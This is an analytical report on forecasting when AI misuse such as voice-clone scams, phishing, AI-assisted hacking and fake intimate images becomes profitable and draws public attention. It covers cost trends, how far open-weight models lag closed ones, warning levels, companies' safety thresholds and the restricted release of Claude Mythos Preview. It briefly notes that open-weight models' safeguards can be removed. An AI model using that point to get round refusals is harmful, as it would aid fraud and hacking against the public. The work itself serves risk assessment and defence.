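Misuse can rise suddenly even when the technology improves steadily. In an invented example, a model's score on a persuasion test rises by 10 points every six months. Each 10 points adds 0.1 percentage points to the share of attempts that end in a payment, and each payment is $200. There are 10,000 would-be attackers, whose costs average $0.90 per attempt, and each starts once the average income from an attempt exceeds their own cost.

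| Test score | Attempts that succeed | Income per attempt | Active attackers if costs are similar | Active attackers if costs vary widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | $0.40 | 0 | 478 |
| 30 | 0.3% | $0.60 | 13 | 1,587 |
| 40 | 0.4% | $0.80 | 1,587 | 3,694 |
| 50 | 0.5% | $1.00 | 8,413 | 6,306 |
| 60 | 0.6% | $1.20 | 9,987 | 8,413 |

In both columns the costs follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 10 cents where costs are similar and 30 cents where they vary widely. With similar costs, the number of attackers goes from 13 to 8,413 in a year, while the score rises from 30 to 50. Successful attacks increase about 1,080-fold, because each attempt is also more likely to work. With widely varying costs, the number of attackers only quadruples over the same year.

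A forecaster who watched only incidents would have seen almost none at a score of 30, yet six months later there would be more than 100 times as many attackers. A low, flat incident count is therefore weak evidence of safety when many people are close to breaking even.

Attackers' costs vary more in some groups than in others. Differences in wages alone changed the break-even rate for automated phishing about sevenfold, so a worldwide rise would probably be gradual. Scam compounds in Southeast Asia have more similar costs. If AI became cheaper than their trafficked labour, many of them could switch within a few months of one another. A finished tool can also make attackers' costs more similar, because buyers don't have to pay to develop it.

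Attackers also lower each other's success rates. If thousands of new scammers made targets more careful and success fell from 0.5% back to 0.4%, the scam would be profitable for only 1,587 of them. The number of attackers would settle between 1,587 and 8,413, so a forecast that ignores this adaptation will overestimate the peak.

### A cost forecast

Cost is the easiest part of the chain to project, because researchers have measured how quickly it falls. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

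Suppose an automated phone scam costs $3 per attempt in December 2026 and becomes worthwhile at $0.30. The time until it crosses that threshold is:

years = ln(present cost ÷ target cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall) = ln 10 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.9

That gives a date around the end of October 2027. The date depends heavily on the rate chosen, and Roodman and Bye give several. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, perhaps because the developer can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

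| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Months from $3 to $0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| A score that models have only just reached | 75-fold | 6 |
| Mathematics tests | 16- to 19-fold | 9 to 10 |
| Average | 13-fold | 11 |
| Games | 7- to 10-fold | 12 to 14 |
| A score that models reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 18 |

The dates therefore run from June 2027 to June 2028. If language models have been able to hold the necessary conversation for two years, the later date is the better guess.

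*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates instead that the price of a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year, so a tenfold drop would take 12 to 17 months. Epoch AI earlier found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* also finds that the price of running the most advanced models is rising, so a misuse that only the newest model can carry out may stay expensive until cheaper models can do it too.

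A general trend can be right about AI but fail for a particular misuse, for example because AI may be only part of the cost. If $0.20 of the $3 pays for phone lines and stolen contact lists, the AI part has to fall 28-fold, from $2.80 to $0.10, which takes almost 16 months at the average rate. If those other costs come to $0.30 or more, cheaper AI can never bring the total below the threshold. In the 2024 phishing calculation, human time accounted for 9 of the 14 cents per automated email, so even free computing would have saved little more than a third.

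Sellers may also keep the savings. Prices on nudification websites averaged 31 cents per image in July 2024 and had hardly changed by March 2026, though a 13-fold annual fall would have cut the average to less than half a cent. Those sites use image generators, while Roodman and Bye measured language models. They also call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. For any misuse that people buy as a finished service, the advertised price is a better starting point than a benchmark trend.

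### From restricted models to open ones

The cheapest model capable of the misuse may refuse to help. If refusals are the main obstacle, the relevant date is when an open-weight model, whose safeguards can be removed, reaches the same level of capability.

Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind this estimate. In October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. That put it between closed models from March (157) and April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

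Other measurements give shorter lags. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own hacking tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from tests of single skills, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, where a model has to carry out many steps in order. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same leading open model, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall.

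For general ability, Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model was 93 days behind and the best American one was 177 days behind. A forecaster could reasonably use a lag of three to seven months, choosing the upper end for misuse that involves long hacking operations.

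The effect of this lag on the forecast depends on whether costs fall for all models during it. Suppose a closed model first makes the phone scam possible at $3 per attempt, and an equally capable open model follows six and a half months later. If the open model also starts at $3 and its cost then falls 13-fold a year, the scam reaches $0.30 about 17 months after the closed model made it possible. If costs for all models fall at that rate during the lag, the open model starts at about $0.75, and the scam reaches $0.30 after about 11 months.

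AISI's prices support the shorter wait. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, while the closed model it matched, released four months earlier, cost $15.17. The 2.5-fold difference is close to what the 13-fold trend predicts for four months. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for a closed model released five months earlier. That drop is far larger than the trend predicts. These are developers' advertised prices, so an offender's real costs may differ.

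AISI warns against applying its results to abilities other than hacking, and there is no reason to expect the same lag between closed and open models in voice cloning or video. The lag is also irrelevant if the closed service doesn't refuse the request. The people who used Grok to undress strangers in images and the maker of the fake Biden call didn't have to wait for an open model.

### Bayesian networks

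Forecasters need a way to combine evidence as different as test scores, click rates and black-market prices. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2026) proposes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows. Each node has a few possible states, with a probability for each. An arrow means that the state of the node it starts from changes the probabilities of the node it points to.

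Jackson and colleagues use phishing as their example. Some nodes describe the attack, such as "AI Linguistic Mastery", and others describe the defence, such as "Technical Email Filtering". The arrows lead to a final node for whether an employee opens a malicious email. The researchers also list evidence that could supply the probabilities: capability tests for realistic writing, the prices of criminal AI services for automation, and studies of employees for whether retraining works.

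A network with only three nodes is enough to show the arithmetic. The numbers here are invented. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI writes at an expert level and a 50% chance that a company's filter is weak. The chance that an employee opens the email depends on both:

| | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|
| Expert writing | 20% | 4% |
| Ordinary writing | 10% | 1% |

Weighting each cell by its probability gives an overall chance of 9.4%. Now a new model passes a writing test that expert-level models pass 90% of the time and ordinary ones 30% of the time. Bayes' rule updates the probability of expert writing:

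(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 82%

The chance that an employee opens the email rises to 10.8%. The increase is small because writing quality is only one influence on the result, and the forecaster already thought expert writing likely. The forecaster can also reason from a result back to its causes. If the company learns only that an employee opened a malicious email, the probability that its filter is weak rises from 50% to 85%.

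The 90% and the 30% would be the hardest numbers to find in a real forecast. Jackson and colleagues conclude that there is still no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Their diagram shows which variables matter and how they connect, but they leave most of the probabilities to future work. The diagram also ends when the employee opens the email. It would need more nodes for the payment, the number of attackers and the public reaction, which have the least data.

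Some of the available data could push the probabilities in the wrong direction. The paper reports that recorded phishing attacks rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. That period begins more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so the rise is poor evidence of AI's contribution. Jackson and colleagues also take the 2024 phishing trial as a sign that AI matched human experts. Adding the German trial to the network should lower the probability of expert-level AI writing, but only partly, because the German researchers used small models.

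Such corrections are easy to make and see in a network. Two people who disagree about the result can compare their tables and find which probability accounts for the difference. But the probabilities and arrows need regular revision as attackers and defenders change their methods.

### Trends, experts and published mappings

Trend extrapolation works best for the first link. Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one index, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first *reasoning models* appeared. These models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

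Such a trend can break. The faster line starts at a score of 136.6 in September 2024. At the slower line's 6 points a year, the best model would have gone from there to 174 near the end of 2030. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above even what the trend for reasoning models had predicted. A forecast based on the slower line would have been four years late, compared with only some months for the faster line.

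Some measures also stop registering progress as they near their limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that US adults correctly identified AI-made images about 71% of the time for early Midjourney models, but only 54% of the time for models released since 2025. Guessing gives 50%, so this score can barely fall further. Image generators can still become cheaper and better at following prompts, but a forecaster who relied on the realism score would see little further change.

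Experts can estimate quantities for which there is no trend, such as the number of people who would try a new kind of attack. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the effect of AI on one of the study's nine kinds of attack. The experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again, a procedure called a *Delphi study*. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, so they were least certain about the link where sudden rises are most likely. They also disagreed more when the AI in question was more capable.

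The researchers also had language models play the part of experts. The models gave probabilities close to those the humans gave, but they tended to predict smaller increases in quantities and expressed less uncertainty about them. Nobody yet knows which group was closer to the truth, so the models' narrower ranges are no reason to trust them more.

Published work on predicting danger from evaluations tries to establish in advance how much risk a given score implies. For example, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* used a workshop to turn scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, into probabilities for one step of an attack. The paper suggests that forecasters could use the result to make indicative estimates about future models. They would then only need to predict when a model will reach a given score, which they can do by extrapolating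 the trend in scores. AI companies' own thresholds, by comparison, mostly concern capability alone.

The method still depends partly on expert opinion, because experts supply the mapping. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The method's main advantage is that it can be shown to be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears in the yearly figures, its makers know they must review it. A forecast of "significantly" more damage is much harder to test.

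The same paper describes two alternatives that avoid some of the guesswork. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 real incidents and looked for *bottlenecks*, steps that take at least 10% of an attacker's resources. They then measured how much AI cuts the cost of those steps. This method suits misuse for profit, where people decide whether to attack largely based on cost. Wisakanto and colleagues use bands that each span an order of magnitude, such as 100 to 1,000. A band like that is about as precise as the evidence allows for the number of attackers.

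For the phone scam, a forecaster could combine three methods, since each is weak for some of the estimates. Trends could be used to estimate when AI will reach the required test score and how fast the cost will fall. A trial with real people could measure the success rate, and experts could estimate the number of attackers, with a wide range.

### From harm to salience

The past cases are of little help in predicting when public attention will rise. It rose anywhere from 11 months before the first documented misuse to 69 months after it, so the average gap would not be a useful forecast.

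Part of the spread is due to luck, and would remain even if the forecaster knew exactly how often incidents occur and what share of them become national stories. Suppose again that one incident in 200 becomes a national story. If 10 incidents occur a month, independently and at a steady rate, there is a 10% chance that the story comes within about two months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 46. With 100 incidents a month, the same range runs from six days to four and a half months. The upper end is always about 22 times the lower one.

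Institutions can add further delay. Jackson and colleagues cite Chauncey Starr's 1969 work on *involuntary risks*, which people face because of someone else's decisions. Most people who receive scam calls, for example, have no say in how developers release voice models. Because the people harmed don't control the technology, it takes time for public opinion to force a change.

AI hacking shows that attention can arrive in stages. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and international warnings followed. The wider alarm came about six months later, after a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. A forecaster would have needed one date for when specialists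 would become concerned and another for when the press would adopt a name for the problem, and could not have predicted October from the test scores or the cost trend.

For the phone scam, the central estimate for the cost crossing was the end of October 2027. If 10 incidents a month follow and one in 200 becomes a national story, the chance of at least one such story by the end of 2028 is about 50%. With 100 incidents a month, at least one is almost certain. With 10 a month and only one in 2,000 becoming a national story, the chance falls to 7%. Nobody has measured the incident rate or the share that become national stories for a scam that barely exists yet, so a forecaster should give a probability for each of several deadlines and leave some probability that sustained attention never comes. Sustained attention would take more than a single national story, because such coverage soon fades.

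## Setting warning levels before the crossing

A forecast date helps a bank, a regulator or a school only if it leaves them enough time to act. A *warning level* is a measured value, set below the threshold, at which preparation must start. The *lead time* between the warning and the crossing must be at least as long as the response takes.

### How far below the threshold

The gap between the warning level and the threshold should be at least:

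margin = rate of progress × response time + allowance for measurement error + allowance for jumps

In the invented example of the persuasion test, a model's score rose by 10 points every six months, and half the would-be attackers could make money once it reached 45. Suppose a bank needs nine months to introduce a new check on callers. If researchers repeat the test every three months, the score can pass the warning level up to three months before anyone knows. The response time is therefore 12 months, during which the score rises by 20 points. Suppose also that a single test run can be wrong by 3 points.

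The size of a possible jump is harder to choose, but there is one measured case. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking tests. Seven months of progress on the persuasion test is about 12 points, so:

warning level = 45 − (20 + 3 + 12) = 10

If progress then stays on trend, the score takes 21 months to rise from 10 to 45, and the bank is ready at least nine months early because of the two allowances. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the jump runs from 3 to 13 months. An allowance of 13 months would use about 22 points and lower the warning level to zero, so the bank would have to start at once. Nobody has measured how large jumps in persuasion are, so a figure taken from hacking may be too high or too low.

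When a cost falls by a constant factor each year, the warning level should be a multiple of the threshold. The automated phone scam became worthwhile at $0.30 per attempt, and its cost fell 13-fold a year. A bank that needs a year to prepare must start when an attempt costs 13 × $0.30, or $3.90. If it starts in December 2026, at the assumed price of $3, it will be about a month late. With a further seven months to allow for jumps, it should have started at about $17.

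### When an early start is worth the cost

The margin gives the latest safe moment to start, but preparation may cost more than the harm it prevents. A simple rule compares the two:

start now if: cost of an early start < probability of the crossing × harm that only an early start prevents

The relevant probability is that the crossing comes before a check started later would be ready. The relevant downside is only what the bank loses by acting now instead of later, such as the inconvenience to honest callers and the risk of building the wrong check.

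Suppose an early start costs the bank $2 million. If the bank is unprepared when the crossing happens, its customers lose $20 million before it catches up, and the new check would have prevented 60% of that, or $12 million. The break-even probability is 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%. This gives policymakers a way through the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, because they can act without proof that the crossing is coming, as long as they have enough evidence to put its probability above 17%.

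The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the bank refunds only a tenth of what customers lose, starting early saves it at most $1.2 million, so it will wait even if the crossing is certain. A regulator that counts the customers' losses would tell the bank to start early.

Preparing in stages makes false alarms cheaper. If a $50,000 plan would cut three months from the response, the bank can write the plan when the score reaches 10 and delay the expensive work until it reaches 15.

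### What AI companies' frameworks cover

Leading AI developers publish their own thresholds. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe what a company will do if a model becomes capable of serious harm. Most of these commitments are voluntary, though GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

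The thresholds mostly concern catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues collected the companies' thresholds for cyber risks in January 2026. The table lists some of them, with Meta's updated to the version it adopted in April.

| Company | What the cyber threshold describes | Covers fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("high") | Automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or finding and exploiting useful software flaws | No |
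| Google | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | No |
| Amazon | Enabling a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their use | No |
| Microsoft ("high") | Meaningful help for less skilled attackers with highly disruptive attacks | No |
| Magic | Cutting an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, among other tests | No |
| Meta | Breaking into networks, exploiting unknown flaws, and large-scale fraud | Yes |

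None of these thresholds mentions cloned voices or intimate images. xAI, the company behind Grok, had thresholds only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in January 2026, when Grok was posting millions of sexualised pictures.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks, has a similar scope. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had issued four further versions by July, including version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. A forecaster who cites one of its thresholds should therefore give the version number.

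Most of the thresholds have no number from which to subtract a margin. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Because that margin is described only in words, outsiders can't tell when a model has come too close. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that setting and testing thresholds can be difficult.

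Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sets a numerical warning level for hacking. Meta gives a model simple, self-contained hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. If the model solves at least 75% in any category, Meta treats it as "high" risk and delays the planned release until the company has run harder, more realistic tests. The puzzles are far easier than a real attack, so Meta gets the warning before a model can carry one out.

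A warning level stops being useful once every new model passes it. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says the model scored about 97% on one set of puzzles but completed only one of ten simulated network attacks, and only once in 20 attempts. Meta still could not rule out "high" risk before safeguards, and released the model with added protections. The next useful warning level would have to be based on the harder tests, such as the simulated attacks.

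### Meta's threshold for fraud

In its first framework, Meta (2025) listed "widespread economic damage" from large-scale fraud and scams among the catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent. A model would approach this threshold if it could run a long scam from start to finish, including winning the victim's trust and moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market.

Meta kept the threshold in the 2026 version but reworded it. It added extortion to the outcome and named phishing and impersonation among the scams, so voice-clone fraud could fall within the threshold. Under the new comparison, a model must make scams much cheaper or faster than they would be without advanced AI. Investigators can look up black-market prices, but the cost of fraud without advanced AI becomes harder to estimate every year. Neither version gives a number for the fraud threshold.

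The consequences are also milder in the 2026 version. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would not release a "high" risk model until it had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a "critical" one if it could not. Under the 2026 version, Meta can continue developing a "critical" model if it keeps the catastrophic risk within acceptable levels.

Meta applied the fraud threshold in April 2026. For Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Charlemagne Labs analysed the economics of scams and concluded that AI could help criminals most with tasks other than persuasion, such as hacking and researching targets. The company also supplied a test of 852 scenarios in which the model being tested tried to persuade a victim to do things like click a link or install software. Another AI model played the victim and was told to be sceptical. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, and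 the best of four open-weight models scored 54.0. Meta decided that such a small improvement could not produce the sudden growth in fraud that its threshold describes.

The cost analysis supports that decision better than the test does. The framework compares a model with a world without advanced AI, so a narrow lead over other AI models is not the relevant measure. If each developer checks only that its model is little better than the last one, all of them can pass while scams become steadily easier to carry out. The test's conversations also lasted at most five turns, whereas romance-baiting takes weeks.

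Meta repeated the test in July without publishing a separate verdict on fraud. The new model scored 5.1. A fall that large in three months almost certainly reflects a change in the test or its scoring, since the model had improved at most other things. The two results therefore can't be used to estimate the rate of progress, which is needed to set a warning level.

### Who should set thresholds for everyday harms

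Meta includes an outcome in its framework only if it is plausible, catastrophic, impossible at that scale without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Fake nudes fail this test because cheap websites already make them and the harm builds up one victim at a time. Meta leaves gradual harms to its other safety processes. So a company may still prohibit a misuse that its framework omits, but it has published no warning level at which extra preparation for that misuse begins.

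There is a reasonable case for leaving it that way. A developer can measure how persuasive its model is, but whether a scam makes money also depends on how quickly a bank stops a transfer, how many fake accounts a platform removes and whether the police make arrests. Meta (2026) describes a joint operation with the FBI, the Thai police and other agencies in which it disabled more than 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres and contributed to 21 arrests. A score on a persuasion test could not have predicted the effect of that operation. If one developer turns a criminal away, the criminal can also use another company's model, or an open-weight model a few months later.

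Banks and police can't test a model before its release, so only the developer can warn them that early. Crossing the developer's threshold could oblige it to tell banks, phone companies and platforms what the model can do, without necessarily blocking the release. Each of them could then use its own response time and estimate of losses to decide when to act. A regulator could set the threshold, since a developer bears even less of the victims' losses than a bank does.

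The objection is also much weaker where one company controls both the tool and the platform where the harm happens, as with Grok on X. A threshold for intimate images could have led the company to restrict the image-editing feature before releasing it. The developer of an open-weight model can do little after release, so warning others early matters more.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within a few weeks, Anthropic's staff had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

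Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach this level before long and wanted to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

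By the time of the announcement, the model had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic justified the restriction by what it had seen the model do, without citing a score it had set beforehand. Outsiders therefore had no warning before the capability existed, and any time to prepare had to come from delaying access to it.

Independent tests supported the claim of a large advance. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed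 against a well-protected company.

Epoch AI's review in June separated two abilities that much of the public argument had treated as one. One is exploiting a known flaw. Epoch AI combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure this ability, and found the seven-month jump. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had thought GPT-5.5 equal to Mythos Preview because they were looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, or at tests that both models had almost fully solved.

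The gain in the other ability, finding flaws, is unclear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The organisations were also searching much harder, with Anthropic paying for a lot of the computing, so a much better model may not be the only cause. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found just one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, partners reported relatively few false alarms, which saves the people who check the results a lot of time.

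A capability can cross an important threshold without a sudden jump. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argued that the model was on trend, given its size and the time since earlier models, but that AI's hacking ability had now become frightening. On that view, a forecaster who looked only for breaks in the trend would have missed the crossing.

### What the delay bought

The full restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. According to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

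If a software company had followed the trend, expected this level of ability in November 2026 and needed six months to prepare, it would have planned to start in May, a month after Mythos Preview was announced. Because of the jump, it would have lost seven months of preparation time and regained about two during the nine weeks. Safeguards on the public model may have added more time, because attackers could not freely use its full ability. That protection would weaken once an open-weight model caught up, probably three to seven months after April.

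The delay gave partners time to repair software, and the surge in recorded flaws suggests they used that time. But some of the recorded flaws may not have been repaired, and older models might have found some of them if someone had funded an equally large search. The number of serious flaws fixed before attackers had a comparable model would be a better measure of what the delay achieved.

Restricted access has since become a lasting arrangement. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for security professionals it approves.

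Giving defenders early access to a model would help less against fraud than against software attacks. A software company that uses the model to find a flaw can repair it for all its users, so defenders benefit directly from the ability that makes the model dangerous. A bank with early access to a voice-cloning model could test its own checks on callers, but it could not make its customers better at recognising a scammer imitating a grandson's voice.

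### Concern before widespread harm

Specialists became concerned before Mythos Preview had caused any known harm. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat progress in AI hacking as a national security risk that needed urgent action. The wider alarm of "Black October" came six months later. The software flaw disclosures behind that alarm are a poor measure of how many victims there were, because disclosures also increase when defenders search harder.

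AI-assisted hacking already had victims by then. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to do 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Concern about Mythos Preview therefore came after the first documented misuse of AI for hacking, but apparently before widespread harm.

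This order of events fits the capability account, since test results and a demonstration set off the concern without a new attack. But Anthropic's decision to withhold the model was itself dramatic news, and the same results might have caused less alarm in a routine release. The public learned of the ability and the restriction on the same day, so we can't tell from the timing which mattered more.

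## Checking forecasts against what happened

A warning level depends on a forecast, and some forecasts of AI misuse are now old enough to check. Suppose someone predicted in 2023 that fake videos would mislead millions of voters about a candidate by the end of 2024. The prediction could be wrong about the date (it happens in 2026), the form (the fakes are phone calls), the victims (the fakes mostly hurt schoolgirls), or the scale (they mislead only a few thousand voters).

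A forecast that is wrong about timing may waste less preparation than one that is wrong about the type of misuse. Defences built two years early may still be useful when the misuse arrives, but a video detector doesn't protect someone who answers a scam call.

A detailed forecast is also less likely to be entirely right than it sounds. If a forecaster is 70% sure of the date, 60% sure of the form, 60% sure of the victim and 40% sure of the scale, and these are independent, the chance that all four are right is only about 10%. Scoring each part separately gives credit for the parts that were right. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, so someone who gave 80% to an event that never happened scores 0.64, while someone who gave it 10%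 scores 0.01.

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

The best-known early warning is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which drew on a workshop held in Oxford a year earlier. It covers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years, by about February 2023. Brundage and colleagues did not intend their scenarios as "definitive forecasts", so it would be unfair to count each one as a failed prediction, but the scenarios show what well-informed people thought worth preparing for.

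A year later, OpenAI acted on a similar worry. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions. It held back the others because people might use them to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

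| | What they expected | What came, and when | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (2018) | Automated spear phishing on a mass scale | Easy tool in November 2022, first documented misuse in February 2024 | Date, by up to a year |
| Text (2018) | Chatbots that win a target's trust in long conversations | By late 2024, scam workers used ChatGPT to draft and translate messages, but people still ran the scams | Scale |
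| Text (2019) | Fake news, email impersonation and online abuse written by GPT-2 | Talk of misuse in 2019, but no sign that anyone was building the tools | Date, too early |
| Voice (2018) | Cloned voices for impersonation and disinformation | Company fraud in August 2019, calls to families from 2023 | None clear |
| Images and video (2018) | Realistic videos of state leaders making inflammatory remarks | Mostly sexual images of women and girls | Form and victim |

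The last row shows the worst omission. None of the 2018 report's scenarios involves fake sexual images, although users of r/deepfakes were already making them. Reddit closed that forum the month the report appeared.

Brundage and colleagues forecast impersonation more accurately. They suggested that chatbots might "perhaps eventually" pose as a particular person in a video chat. In 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which, according to Raza, every other participant was synthetic. This was the kind of impersonation they had described, though it did not necessarily involve a chatbot.

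In a 2017 survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents believed that someone would use AI for attacks within 12 months. Nobody can score that forecast properly because, although no well-documented attack came before the deadline, AI-written phishing could have gone unnoticed.

GPT-2 came close to the realism threshold in 2019. Researchers at Cornell University had the model continue a New York Times article and picked the most readable results. Readers found the best samples from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, a rate similar to that for real Times articles. Yet when OpenAI watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, it found some discussion of misuse but no code. Those taking part showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of GPT-2 prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

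GPT-2 was not yet accessible enough. Getting it to write convincing messages consistently, without a person checking them, was still difficult. Solaiman and colleagues expected that an easy interface would eventually open such misuse to unskilled people, but found it "hard to predict exactly when". They were right about the threshold, and ChatGPT provided such an interface three years after the full release of GPT-2.

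The effect of the nine-month delay is hard to judge. Students at Brown University published a similar model before OpenAI released its largest one, so a determined offender did not have to wait. Stability AI tried the same method in 2022, and it failed much faster. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the company first offered Stable Diffusion only on its own computers, but the weights leaked 12 days later. Many more people were ready to misuse Stable Diffusion than OpenAI's model.

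The fake news that OpenAI had warned about did appear. In October 2026 the company reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. The operatives had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, and some legitimate outlets published them (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes*). This was probably not the first such operation, but it came more than seven years after the warning. It was also the work of a state, which Solaiman and colleagues had thought the kind of actor most likely to misuse GPT-2 and hardest to observe.

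### The election wave of 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and blamed AI for amplifying them. The United States, India, Indonesia, the United Kingdom and the European Union all held elections that year. Raza finds no documented case in which a deepfake video decided any of these elections.

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, examines uses of AI in the 2024 elections that WIRED had collected. In 39 of the 78 cases, nobody was trying to deceive. For example, one candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that, for each of the deceptive cases, a video editor or voice actor could have made something similar without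 AI for a few hundred dollars at most. They argue that reaching people who wanted to believe a fake was always a bigger obstacle than making one.

AI played a small part by other counts too. The Alan Turing Institute found 27 AI-made items that went viral during the European elections, and VICE reports that they mostly reached people who already agreed with them. In the United States, PolitiFact notes that AI did not drive two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief.

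Some deepfakes did appear, however. In *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 fake images, videos and audio clips that circulated around the US election between May and December 2024. New fakes became more frequent shortly before major campaign events, and people liked and commented on them more at those times. The timing was close to what forecasters had feared, but the scale, at about one fake a day, was smaller. Likes and comments don't measure whether the fakes changed anyone's mind.

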